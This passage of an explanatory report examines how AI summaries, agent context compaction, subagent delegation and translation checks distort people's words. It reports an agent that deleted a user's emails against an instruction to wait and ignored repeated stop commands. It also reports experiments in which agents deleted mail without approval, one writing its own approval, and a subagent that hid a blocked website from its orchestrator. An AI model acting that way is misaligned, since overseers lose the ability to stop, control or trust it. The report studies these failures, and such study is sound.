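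People also bring expectations to the task. The Scottish officials thought Consult made the themes less biased because it worked from the responses rather than their expectations. They still wanted some control, because they knew what decisions the policy had to cover. For instance, they split a theme covering all legally protected characteristics into a separate theme for each one.

### Interviews that help shape an AI model

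AI companies also pool people's views to decide how their models should behave. Anthropic (2025) introduced Anthropic Interviewer, a version of its model Claude that interviews people by text for 10 to 15 minutes. In a pilot with 1,250 professionals, about 97% rated the conversation at least 5 out of 7 for how well it captured their thoughts. They rated the interview before they could see how Anthropic would classify their answers, so the figure is not evidence that the analysis was accurate. Anthropic did publish the pilot transcripts, so outsiders can check its conclusions.

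A much larger round followed in December 2025, with 80,508 Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages. Anthropic published the results in March 2026 as *What 81,000 people want from AI* and says they inform how it builds Claude. The respondents' words changed at several points.

| Step | What happened to the words | Could respondents correct it? |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | Claude often restated an answer before asking the next question | Yes, by replying in the chat |
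| Classification | Claude assigned each person one main hope and any number of concerns, and scored their attitude to AI | Anthropic describes no way to do so |
| Quotation | Claude picked out quotations, and staff reviewed them to remove identifying details | Anthropic describes no way to do so |
| Publication | Most answers became part of a percentage | Only by objecting afterwards |

The restatements could change what someone meant. One respondent posted the full transcript of their interview in a blog post, *anthropic research subject #80,508*. They had told Claude that a chatbot once encouraged them to dwell on their insecurities, leaving them "lost in a pretty bad mental space" for a few days. Claude replied that "losing your sense of self" sounded frightening, which is a stronger claim. The respondent answered the next question without correcting this, and Claude's closing summary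 again described them as losing themselves. If the classifier reads both sides of a transcript, it could treat Claude's version as part of the answer. The interview didn't stay in the respondent's chat history, so they could compare the two versions only because they had saved a copy.

Follow-up questions can also bring out what a fixed questionnaire would miss. Many people first said they wanted to be more productive, then explained that they really wanted more time with their families. But Anthropic recorded only one main hope for each person, so someone who wanted both better work and more free time was counted under just one.

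The list of concerns has a cut-off much like the tram summary's. Thirteen concerns, each raised by at least 6.7% of people, get their own description and quotation. Concerns raised by 5% or fewer share one sentence. One of these is harm to children and other vulnerable groups, raised by 3% of people (about 2,400). Readers learn that the concern exists, but not what these people had seen or feared.

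The counts also depend on how Anthropic defined each category. In one part of the report, 26.7% of people are concerned about unreliability, based on answers to a question about how AI could develop badly. In another part, which covers the whole interview, the figure is 37%. Both may be right, but a developer who saw only the first would think the problem was less common than a developer who saw only the second.

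Even a quotation may not be exact. An Indian lawyer's remark about learning with AI appears twice. The longer version includes the words "the English felt beyond my abilities", about Shakespeare, and the shorter one omits them without marking the cut. This cut is harmless, but readers can't detect similar cuts when only one version of a quotation appears. The quotations are in English, and the main report doesn't explain who or what translated the interviews held in other languages.

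Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) used the same interviews to answer new questions. Claude inferred people's occupations, career stages and productivity gains from what they happened to mention. It rated one person's productivity gain 5 out of 7 based on a remark about finishing four hours' work in half the time, although they gave no score themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that the interviewer didn't ask directly about many of these things and that the inferences could be wrong.

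Counting concerns can also hide the main disagreement. In a separate 2026 survey of Americans, Anthropic found that people differed about AI largely in how strongly they held their views. A count would treat someone mildly uneasy about losing their job the same as someone who thinks about it constantly.

### Turning people's views into principles

Developers can also turn public views into written principles and train a model to follow them. Anthropic did this in an earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI. Members of the public proposed statements about how a model should behave and voted on each other's proposals. The researchers then merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions.

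People can see exactly what they are supporting when they vote, but the researchers then merge and rewrite the statements. Suppose people vote for "The AI should admit when it isn't sure, above all about medicines", and the researchers rewrite it as "Choose the answer that is more honest about uncertainty." The new wording keeps the general idea but loses the priority that voters gave to medicines. Voters could catch this only if the researchers showed them the final wording.

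In a method called Inverse Constitutional AI, participants see pairs of answers and pick the better one, and a language model proposes principles that might explain their choices. The method then keeps the principles that best help a model predict those choices. The participants don't write anything, so the model has to guess their reasons. If someone picks a short answer because it is correct, their choice may help produce a principle that favours short answers.

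This method can also lose rare but serious reasons. If people made 20 out of 1,000 choices because one of the answers warned about a dangerous combination of drugs, a principle about such warnings could improve the predictions by at most two percentage points. It might easily be left out in favor of one about tone or length. Asking participants to approve the final list wouldn't necessarily restore it, because they might agree with every principle listed without noticing that the one about warnings was missing.

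## What happens to instructions when AI agents summarise or pass them on?

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions the model requests, such as opening a file or deleting an email. When an agent summarises its conversation with a user, usually only the agent reads the summary, which it then acts on, whereas officials and developers read the reports that AI systems write about public feedback. The user is the principal, and the same model is often both intermediary and recipient, because it condenses the user's instructions and then works from the condensed version.

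In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, connected an agent called OpenClaw to a large email inbox. Yue asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting emails anyway. According to Yue's posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), Yue typed "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and then "STOP OPENCLAW" from a phone within about two minutes, but the deletions continued until Yue ran to the computer hosting the agent and shut it down.

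Yue blamed context compaction, in which an agent replaces its earlier conversation with a summary. The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and the agent "lost my original instruction". The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records this explanation as Yue's own. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue had already removed all the "be proactive" instructions found in the agent's files, but wrote, "Maybe I missed something". The agent later admitted to breaking the instruction, but a model generates such an admission from the text of the conversation, so it reveals little about the cause.

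Reports also differ on how much the agent deleted. Fortune (2026) wrote that it deleted the entire inbox, Windows Central wrote that it deleted hundreds of emails, and the AI Incident Database records only an attempt to delete emails.

### How an agent condenses its own conversation

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe a design that most popular agents share. For each call to the model, the program sends the whole conversation so far. This includes the developer's fixed instructions (the system prompt), the user's messages, the model's replies and the result of every action. The context window limits how much the program can send, measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A few pages of emails can use up more of it than everything the user types. Compaction then works like this:

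1. Before a call, the program compares the length of the conversation with a threshold, such as 95% of the context window.
2. If the conversation is too long, the program asks a model to summarise whatever it will need to continue.
3. The summary replaces the conversation. The program still sends the system prompt with every call, but it no longer sends the user's original messages, although some agents keep the most recent ones.
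4. The model continues from the summary. When the conversation grows too long again, the next summary condenses the previous one along with everything since.

Agents often store the full conversation on disk, but the model doesn't normally see it again. Summarising the full record afresh for every request would be too slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that condensing 800,000 tokens to 100,000 with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes.

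This design may also explain why the agent ignored Yue's orders to stop, which the loss of an earlier instruction can't explain. In the loop that Tirmazi and colleagues describe, the program reads a new message from the user only after the model has stopped requesting actions. If OpenClaw worked this way, it would not have read Yue's messages until the deletions were finished. This is a guess, but if it is right, a second fault unrelated to compaction made the accident worse.

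### Recreating the accident

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether compaction could cause deletions like these. They gave gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but delete nothing until told to. The model had a working delete command, and no software check prevented it from using the command. When the conversation passed 100,000 tokens, the model summarised it using the prompt OpenClaw uses. A scripted user then sent messages such as "Keep going" but never approved a deletion.

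The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any session. Afterwards, it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. When the scripted user repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number fell to 13.

The 100 sessions came from only 20 opening runs. Each run produced one summary, which the researchers continued with five different phrases. Five of the 20 summaries kept the instruction. The published counts imply that the agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where it was present (8%). Twenty opening runs without a deletion are less reassuring than 100 would be, because an agent with a 10% chance of deleting something in each run would still complete 20 runs without a deletion about 12% of the time.

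The experiment had no comparison group that worked as long without compaction, and an agent may be more likely to delete emails once it has read most of the inbox. But comparing sessions with and without the reminder still gives good evidence that the missing words mattered, because both started from the same summaries and inboxes.

### Keeping an instruction and obeying it

Yue's instruction was a side constraint, a standing instruction on how the agent may do a task. Removing it leaves the goal of tidying the inbox unchanged but changes which actions are acceptable. For such constraints, Wang and colleagues measure retention (whether the summary still contains the constraint, in any wording) and compliance (whether the model later behaves as the constraint requires).

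A model can break a constraint that it still has. In one session with the reminder, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and deleted an email. In another, it called the delete command while asking for confirmation, and eventually deleted eight emails. A model can also comply with a constraint that a summary has dropped, for example by giving heights in metres when the summary omits "use metric units".

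To separate obedience from luck, the researchers put each of 15 constraints into 50 long conversations of three kinds: ordinary chat, agents using tools, and web research. After compaction, they asked the model to choose between two responses, only one of which complied. Without any constraint, gpt-oss-120b chose the compliant response 46% to 51% of the time, so they corrected for this:

effective retention = (compliance after compaction − compliance with no constraint) ÷ (compliance with the constraint restated at the end − compliance with no constraint)

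In the conversations with tools, compliance was 60.7% after compaction with OpenClaw's prompt, 46.1% with no constraint and 98.4% with the constraint restated. Compliance was therefore 14.6 percentage points above the no-constraint level after compaction, compared with 52.3 points when the constraint was restated, which gives an effective retention of about 28%.

Compaction caused only part of that loss. When the model had the full conversation, including the constraint from 100,000 tokens earlier, it still complied only 65.1% of the time, which the same formula converts to 36%. *Governance Decay* (2026), an earlier paper on compaction, cites a study that found prohibitions weakened as conversations grew longer and attributed this to how models spread their attention over long texts.

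In a test closer to real use, where the model could write freely and call tools such as one that sends email, compaction caused much more of the drop in compliance. The model complied 73% of the time when it had the full conversation and 32% after compaction, only slightly more than the 28% when it was given no constraint. This test covered only six of the 15 constraints.

### What the 17% average hides

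The compaction methods that Wang and colleagues tested kept 17% of the inserted constraints on average. Two of the methods shorten the conversation without summarising it. One keeps only the last five turns, and the other deletes words that a small program scores as dispensable. Both kept almost no constraints. The methods that write summaries kept about 9% for the open models and about 50% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, based on averages of the published rates.

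The table shows how much the results depended on the model, the conversation and the summarising prompt. The general prompt comes from Anthropic's documentation. OpenClaw's prompt has a separate heading for constraints and preferences.

| Model and prompt | Tool use | Web research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
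| GPT-5.4 mini, general prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

GPT-5.4 mini did better even though its conversations were more than twice as long, at 220,000 tokens.

The chat results are probably too pessimistic. The researchers made each 100,000-token chat by joining about 128 separate conversations and put the constraint in the first message. Although the constraint began "For the rest of this session", a careful human note-taker might also assume after 127 more conversations that it had lapsed. The 100,000-token research conversations don't have this problem because each came from a single task, but gpt-oss-120b still lost at least 80% of the constraints in them.

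Retention was far better in short conversations, reaching about 90% at 10,000 tokens for agents using tools. One likely reason is that summaries stay about the same length however much they cover. With OpenClaw's prompt, gpt-oss-120b used 533 tokens on average to summarise 10,000 tokens and 631 to summarise 100,000, so about ten times as much material had to fit into nearly the same space. A small inbox may never trigger compaction, so Yue's weeks of successful testing were weak evidence of what would happen in a large one.

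Retention also depended on where a constraint appeared. With OpenClaw's prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of constraints from the start of a conversation with tools, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end. Users tend to give standing instructions at the start, where retention was lowest. Repeating a constraint or labelling it important helped, but neither made retention reliable. In one comparison, labelling raised retention from 9% to 22%.

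Inserted constraints can seem out of place in a conversation, so Wang and colleagues also used 126 that programmers had written in real requests for software changes. No method kept more than 28.6% of these, but the model still chose the compliant response at least 80% of the time after compaction. The agents had seen the constraints during the earlier work, so their code may already have followed them. Some constraints may also have required only what a sensible programmer would do anyway.

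### Stronger models and longer jobs

Most of those models were small or open. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, tested leading models from early 2026 on jobs that can last for hours. In one job, the agent had to rebuild a program that it could run but whose code it couldn't read. The first message contained three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. Each time the agent compacted its conversation, it was explicitly instructed to include constraints that should persist.

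On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary, 1.93 from the tenth and 2.65 from the thirtieth. The number missing varied greatly between models.

| Model | Average number of rules missing, out of three | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

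Some increase is expected because, as in other relays, later summaries can't restore what an earlier one dropped. But part of the rise probably comes from a change in the mix of models. When all three models had the lowest threshold, the two GPT models compacted three to six times as often as Claude, so the later averages mostly describe the GPT models.

Someone looking only at the finished work would rarely have noticed a problem. The researchers varied the point at which compaction began from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same throughout. But GPT-5.3-Codex's score on a test of replicating research papers fell from about 0.60 when it compacted rarely to 0.38 when it compacted most often.

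Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions in which programmers worked with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. Another Claude model extracted 269 instructions that were still in force before a compaction and checked whether the next summary kept them. The summaries kept 81% overall, but they lost 6% of descriptions of what to build, 36% of instructions on how to work, such as pausing for review between stages, and 37% of limits on what the agent could touch.

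The 81% is a better guide than the 17% to what users of a good coding agent can expect, although it includes many descriptions of the product, which are not side constraints. The differences between categories are based on small numbers, since only 39 of the instructions were about how to work. But the pattern was the same when a model from another company was the judge, with somewhat higher losses overall.

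### Why prohibitions disappear first

Salle and colleagues think that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task. It can't continue without knowing the goal, but it can continue without knowing what is prohibited, just not correctly.

The agent can also recover a goal that the summary omits. If the summary doesn't mention that the user wanted a login page, the agent can still infer this from the half-finished login page in the files. But the files won't show that the user said to leave the payment code alone, because an agent that obeys this instruction doesn't change anything. Similarly, an inbox full of old promotions suggests that someone should clear it out, but not that its owner wanted to be asked first.

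Storing the full conversation may not solve this. In one version of the experiment, the agent saved its whole history to a file before each compaction, and the summary included the file's location. This didn't improve the scores. Saving the history might not protect the rules either, since an agent has little reason to look up a rule that its summary leaves out.

### Do agents break the rules they lose?

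The longer jobs give only weak evidence that agents are more likely to break a rule when a summary drops it. In the program-rebuilding task, Salle and colleagues counted each rule after each summary as one case. Agents broke the rule before the next summary in 23 of the 3,940 cases where it had been dropped (0.6%) and in 3 of the 1,040 where it had been kept (0.3%). In the real coding sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped instructions that became relevant again (29%), compared with 26 of the 137 that had been kept (19%). Both differences could easily be due to chance, and the researchers don't claim that dropping rules causes violations. Ten of the 12 Claude runs that broke a rule did so before the first summary.

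The inbox experiment found a much larger difference, perhaps because of what the lost instruction prohibited. After an agent has listed emails to delete, deleting them is the obvious next step, and the instruction to wait was its only reason not to. By contrast, half of the instructions dropped in the coding sessions didn't become relevant later. The danger of losing a prohibition therefore depends heavily on whether it forbids something the agent would otherwise do next.

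### A separate list of constraints

Wang and colleagues also tried recording constraints separately from the summary. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and added any standing instruction to a list. After compaction, the program attached the list to the end of the summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the constraints, depending on the kind of conversation, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

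Asking for better summaries worked less well than the separate list. When the researchers told two models to preserve every continuing constraint, one kept 25% of those in the chat conversations and the other kept 38%, compared with 90% for the separate list.

Most of the improvement probably comes from making the task easier. The extractor reads one short message at a time instead of searching 100,000 tokens, and the main model then sees the constraints last, where it follows them best. The test constraints were also easy to recognize because they began "For the rest of this session". The extractor is prompted to skip instructions that apply only to the current task and to leave out doubtful cases. Yue's "don't action until I tell you to" was part of a request about one inbox, so an extractor prompted this way could miss it.

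### When one agent writes to another

An agent can avoid some compaction by having another agent read long web pages or files. The model in charge, called the orchestrator, writes a message describing part of the task. A subagent starts a new conversation with that message, does the work and sends back a final answer. Because the subagent never sees what the user wrote, it relies on the orchestrator's rewording of the request. The orchestrator then receives the findings in the subagent's words, without seeing how the subagent reached them.

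*Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works for simple facts. The requests asked for the release years of books, the ages of Nobel laureates, the growth rates of economies or the launch years of products, with up to five items at a time. Half the tests used facts from before the models' training data ended, and half used more recent ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 30B were each tested in four setups, with the same model as orchestrator and subagent. The table gives average accuracy.

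| Set-up | Older facts | Recent facts |
|---|---|---|
| No web search | 53% | 1% |
| One agent with web search | 77% | 75% |
| Orchestrator may delegate | 74% | 64% |
| Orchestrator must delegate | 77% | 66% |

Delegation made little difference to accuracy on older facts but lowered it by about ten percentage points on recent ones. One cause was that orchestrators added details the user hadn't given. The book requests listed titles without saying that they were books, and GPT-5 often added what kind of work they were. When it had to delegate, the kind it added was correct 93% of the time for older titles but only 6% for recent ones.

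If an agent adds a wrong detail to a request, the subagent can end up answering a different question. In one case, a user wanted the release year of *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5 asked its subagent about the Lord Huron song of that name, and the subagent correctly answered 2015. For *The Calamity Club*, another 2026 novel, GPT-5 asked about a film. The subagent came across the novel three times in its search results but guessed 1913, and GPT-5 gave the user that answer.

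A human assistant might also have thought of the song first. The orchestrator's mistake was to present its guess as part of the user's request, so the subagent had no reason to question it. A single agent makes such guesses too, but it still has the user's wording when the search results contradict them. Banning orchestrators from adding details would also remove useful additions. In another case, an orchestrator correctly named the author of a book called *Sebring*, which helped the subagent find the right book.

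Added details can't explain the whole loss. GPT-5's largest drop was on questions about recent economic growth, from 89% alone to 35% when it had to delegate, even though a country and a year are hard to misunderstand. Information was also lost on the way back. In one case, the orchestrator told a subagent to use the World Bank's website, but the website blocked the subagent. The subagent didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. Across the tests, when a website refused access, single agents still answered 73% of the affected items correctly, compared with 54% for agents that had to delegate.

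Telling subagents to report blocked pages raised GPT-5's score on recent growth rates from 35% to 44% but lowered gpt-oss-120b's from 73% to 64%. The models are no longer the best available, and the recent book titles came from only 20 requests, so the exact percentages may not apply to current systems.

The study measured wrong facts, not lost prohibitions, but a subagent depends on the orchestrator at least as much for prohibitions as for facts. If an orchestrator asks it to "clear out the promotional emails", the subagent can't know that the user wanted to approve each deletion. If the orchestrator tells it that the user has already approved the deletions, it can't tell whether that is true.

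## How can anyone tell that a message was changed?

A subagent sees only the orchestrator's version of a request, so it can't tell what the user wrote. People who rely on an intermediary are often in the same position. If an asylum applicant speaks only Tamil and the official doesn't understand it, neither can check the English transcript against the Tamil recording. A manager could check a meeting summary against the full transcript, but asked for the summary to avoid reading the transcript. Readers can't detect the changes from the wording alone, because models write fluently even when they get the meaning wrong.

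Software can compare the source with the rendition, but every method of comparison misses something. Suppose the witness's statement, "I think the guard hit him, maybe twice, but I was behind the door," reaches a Spanish-reading panel as "El guardia lo golpeó dos veces" ("The guard hit him twice"). The Spanish omits both hedges, "I think" and "maybe", and the fact that the witness was behind the door. The table shows the probable results of running five automatic checks on this translation.

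| Check | What it compares | Lost "I think" and "maybe" | Missing door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | The overall meaning of the two texts, as lists of numbers | Probably missed | Lowers the score without showing what is gone |
| Entailment | Whether the source implies each sentence of the rendition | Probably caught | Missed |
| Question answering | The answers that each text gives to the same questions | Partly caught | Caught only if a question covers it |
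| Back-translation | The source and an English translation of the Spanish | Visible to a careful reader | Visible to a careful reader |
| Model judge | Whatever a second language model notices in the two texts | Often caught | Often missed |

### Similar vectors, opposite meanings

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so that texts with related content get similar vectors. Software usually compares two vectors, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

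similarity = (a · b) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

Here a · b means multiplying the vectors number by number and adding the results. Two vectors that point in the same direction score 1.

A similarity score can stay high even when a hedge disappears. If three numbers represent guards, violence and doubt, the source might be (5, 5, 1) and the rendition (5, 5, 0). Their cosine similarity is 50 ÷ (√51 × √50), or about 0.99, although the rendition has lost all the doubt. The numbers in real embeddings don't have such neat labels, but topic tends to dominate them in much the same way.

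*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a US government notice, which said that extra funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a similarity to the original of 0.96, while changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98. Any cut-off that accepts the first change, which only makes the funding sound slightly more likely, must also accept the second, which reverses the meaning.

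Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight of nine embedding models scored the negation as closer to the headline, and the ninth scored a tie. The models did better on average, scoring the paraphrase above the negation for 77% of the sentence pairs that people had rated most alike. That is still a poor result for a check on testimony, since a lost "not" would score at least as well as a harmless rewording in nearly a quarter of cases.

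### Does the source support each sentence?

An entailment test uses a model trained to classify whether one text implies another. The software checks whether the source implies each sentence of the translation or paraphrase. "I think the guard hit him, maybe twice" doesn't imply "The guard hit him twice," so a sensitive test would fail the Spanish version. It would also fail a version that added a baton the source didn't mention.

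The test can't detect that the door was left out, because the rendition contains no sentence about a door to check. It also misses weakened claims. If a witness says "The guard hit him," it follows that the guard may have hit him, so the softened version passes. Entailment is therefore a poor check on models that mostly err towards caution.

A summary can therefore do well on this test and still leave out most of what matters. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people scored faithfulness and completeness separately. Gemma 2 27B scored 87% for faithfulness in English, ahead of GPT-4o, but its summaries covered only 37% of the key facts, compared with GPT-4o's 50%.

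Entailment tests vary greatly in quality. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, asked people to look for errors in short machine-written descriptions of hotels, then measured how well automatic scores agreed with them. An older entailment model had a correlation of 0.08 with the human judgments, and a newer one had 0.67. One embedding measure had a correlation of 0.12. Counting how many words the description shared with its source gave 0.63, although that count would barely change if a "not" were lost.

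Automatic checks can also raise false alarms. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, had GPT-4o reword summaries without changing their meaning, then ran six automatic checks on both versions. Scores often changed when they should have stayed the same. They were especially unreliable for double negatives, such as "the door was not closed" in place of "the door was open", and for legal judgments. Some of these alarms may have been justified, since models often shift meaning when they paraphrase. The researchers checked for this, but they used another entailment model, the kind of tool they were testing.

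The software in that study can also miss contradictions in a long source, because it looks up the passages most similar to each sentence and keeps only the best score. If a witness says "he hit him twice" on page 3 and "no, once" on page 40, a summary that says "twice" can pass because it matches page 3.

### Asking both texts the same questions

*AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) describes a question-answering test for people who can't read the language they are translating into. A model lists the facts in the source and writes questions about them. A program translates the translated text back into the original language. The model answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the back-translation. Different answers suggest an error.

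One way to compare two answers is an F1 score based on the words they share, like the one that Consult's evaluators used for themes. For the witness's statement, the model might ask three questions:

| Question | Answer from the source | Answer from the rendition | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hit him? | the guard | the guard | 1 |
| How many times? | maybe twice | twice | 0.67 |
| Where was the witness? | behind the door | no answer | 0 |

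The average is 0.56, which should prompt someone to look again. Without the third question it is 0.83, and the rendition looks fairly safe. When Ki and colleagues deliberately introduced errors into translations of Covid-19 guidance, those with only a spelling mistake averaged 0.82. Losing a "maybe" could therefore lower the score no more than a spelling mistake does.

The method had difficulty with changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small", and its questions may be part of the reason. Nearly half asked how much of something there was or what something meant, and none of the ten types in the classification covers how sure the speaker was. That omission is reasonable for public health notices, but questions for testimony would need to cover the speaker's certainty.

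On real translation errors in medical texts, a program that accepted or rejected translations by their F1 scores agreed with professional translators' ratings 75.8% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the best rival method. But the scores averaged 0.74 for translations without errors and 0.69 for those with critical errors, a gap so small that a low score for a single sentence is weak evidence that the translation is wrong.

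### Translating it back

Back-translation needs no special software, since most translation apps can reverse direction with one tap. The witness's statement would come back from Spanish as "The guard hit him twice", and anyone who compared it with the original English would see what was missing.

Checking a translation by translating it back works less well when the second translation hides the error. The clerk's "you" in the California app became a Spanish word that was too familiar, but both Spanish words for "you" are translated back as "you", so the clerk would see nothing wrong. Translating back can also add an error, as when a correct Turkish translation of "she is a doctor" comes back as "he is a doctor".

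Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, tested whether back-translation helps people make real decisions. Sixty-five American physicians who knew no Chinese saw 28 sentences from emergency department discharge instructions, along with Google's Chinese translations, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient. They first decided without help. Then 35 of them saw a back-translation, and the other 30 saw a label from a quality estimation program, which scores a translation without a human translation to compare it with. Bilingual physicians had already judged how dangerous each translation was.

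| Instruction | Risk from the Chinese translation | Right decision with back-translation | Right decision with quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resume two epilepsy medicines and take a third for a week | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Start two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| "The orthopedic surgeons drained your knee" | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drink fluids today | Moderate | 89% | 40% |

The program often mislabeled risky translations. Of the nine that posed a moderate or greater risk, it gave only two its lowest rating and described two others as consistent with the source.

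Even so, the quality labels improved physicians' decisions more across all 28 sentences. On a score that rises for confident right answers and falls for confident wrong ones, the average went from 11.2 to 19.6 with the labels. With back-translation it went from 7.9 to 8.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians who saw back-translations were better at judging bad translations, while those who saw labels were better at judging good ones. Back-translation may have worked partly by making physicians more suspicious of all the translations, including the good ones.

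A later experiment combined the two ideas. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked 73 English speakers with little Spanish whether 20 translated sentences about Covid-19 were safe to give to a neighbour. Half the sentences were safe, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Help provided | Correct decisions | Right decisions that became wrong after seeing the help |
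|---|---|---|
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5% | 7.8% |
| Back-translation | 71.6% | 7.2% |
| A language model's written assessment | 69.3% | 13.3% |
| Highlighted errors in the Spanish | 64.7% | 10.0% |

The difference between the first two rows could be due to chance. Highlights did not help significantly, probably because participants couldn't read the highlighted words. Participants rated the written assessments just as helpful as the question tables, although the assessments misled them more often. In most groups, people were better at confirming good translations than at spotting bad ones.

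### Language models as judges

The most flexible automatic check is to give a second language model both texts and ask it what is wrong. The answer depends heavily on which model judges. In the hotel study, two groups of human annotators marked 320 and 315 errors. GPT-4o marked 556 in the same descriptions, often for nonsensical reasons, and Gemma 3 marked 178. OpenAI's o3-mini marked very few, but the ones it marked were accurate. Asking the models to be more lenient made them mark more errors.

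The human annotators were also an unreliable standard. Only 24% passed the attention checks, and experts who reviewed 60 of the errors that annotators had marked rejected 32 of them. Schmidtová and colleagues found that annotators seemed to mark a statement as unsupported when they couldn't quickly find it in a long source. If about half of the human marks were wrong, Gemma's total may have been closer to the truth than either group's.

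Other studies suggest that model judges can be too generous. Yuan and Zhang (2025), in *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, found that a GPT-based judge tended to rate summaries as more faithful than people did. Min and colleagues found that models were systematically biased when they assessed their own summaries, so a model's check of its own work is weak evidence. Kaliutau's experiment showed that judges also became more likely to approve a changed word when another model had reworded the surrounding text.

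Omissions are the hardest changes for language models to detect. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a complete text and a copy with pieces missing, and asked for the missing pieces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best, had an average F1 score of about 70%. When the researchers inserted extra lines into poems instead, the three models they tested found them almost perfectly. The researchers suspect that models miss omissions because they work by relating pieces of text to one another, and a gap gives them no text to relate. Putting a marker wherever a line was missing improved the scores by 36% on average.

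Newer judges also have trouble detecting omissions. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built 500 pairs of clinical notes from recorded or scripted consultations. In each pair, one note was sound and the other had a single fact removed, added or altered. A judge that scores the damaged note lower every time gets 1, and one that guesses gets 0.5. Eight versions of a GPT-based judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. A Gemini model showed the same pattern. Telling the judge to look for missing information helped only slightly, as did asking it eight times.

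The software detected omissions better when it listed the facts established in the consultation and checked the note for each one, rather than checking once whether anything was missing. A version that did this in separate steps flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the sound notes. A version that did everything in a single prompt flagged 36.9% and 6.2%, respectively.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 notes omit something important. The first version would flag about 49 of them, along with 22 sound notes, and miss 151. The second would flag 74, along with 50 sound notes, and miss 126. Most of the flags would be worth following up, but about 15% of the notes without a flag would also be incomplete. According to the companion study, *One note in three* (2026), both methods also miss an omission if the same content appears elsewhere in the note.

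Any such check requires deciding which facts matter. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of missing details, the models agreed barely more than chance would predict until the researchers gave them written rules. *OmitEHR* (2026), a method for hospital records, learns from past summaries instead. It estimates how likely a clinician would be to include each sentence of the record, then checks whether the machine's summary covers the likely ones.

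That approach can copy clinicians' bad habits. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations, and every note had at least one significant discrepancy. Most were missing facts, and some notes made the doctor sound more certain. In one, "i think you've got a little contusion" (a bruise) became a definite diagnosis. Software trained on notes like these may learn to leave out "I think".

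People also miss many errors, but they miss omissions about as often as false statements. In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors of each kind.

### Checks by people

If the speaker was recorded, a second interpreter can translate the recording from scratch. This could reveal any of the changes discussed so far, including a softened insult or a missing "maybe". It works best if the second interpreter hasn't seen the first translation, which could sway them. A difference between the two versions is not always a mistake, as the two English dates for the Tamil month Avani showed, so someone still has to ask the speaker.

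Reading the rendition back to the speaker lets the one person who knows what they meant check it. A speaker can notice that the door is missing without deciding in advance which facts to look for. But if the original interpreter does the reading, it has the same flaw as back-translation. An interpreter who sees "August" in the English record and remembers that the applicant said "Avani" may read it back as "Avani", so the applicant agrees and "August" stays in the record.

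The speaker also has to be willing to object. An exhausted applicant may not want to contradict an official. Even in a relaxed written interview, the person Claude described as "losing your sense of self" did not correct the exaggeration. So a simple "yes" from the speaker is weak evidence that a paraphrase or translation is accurate.

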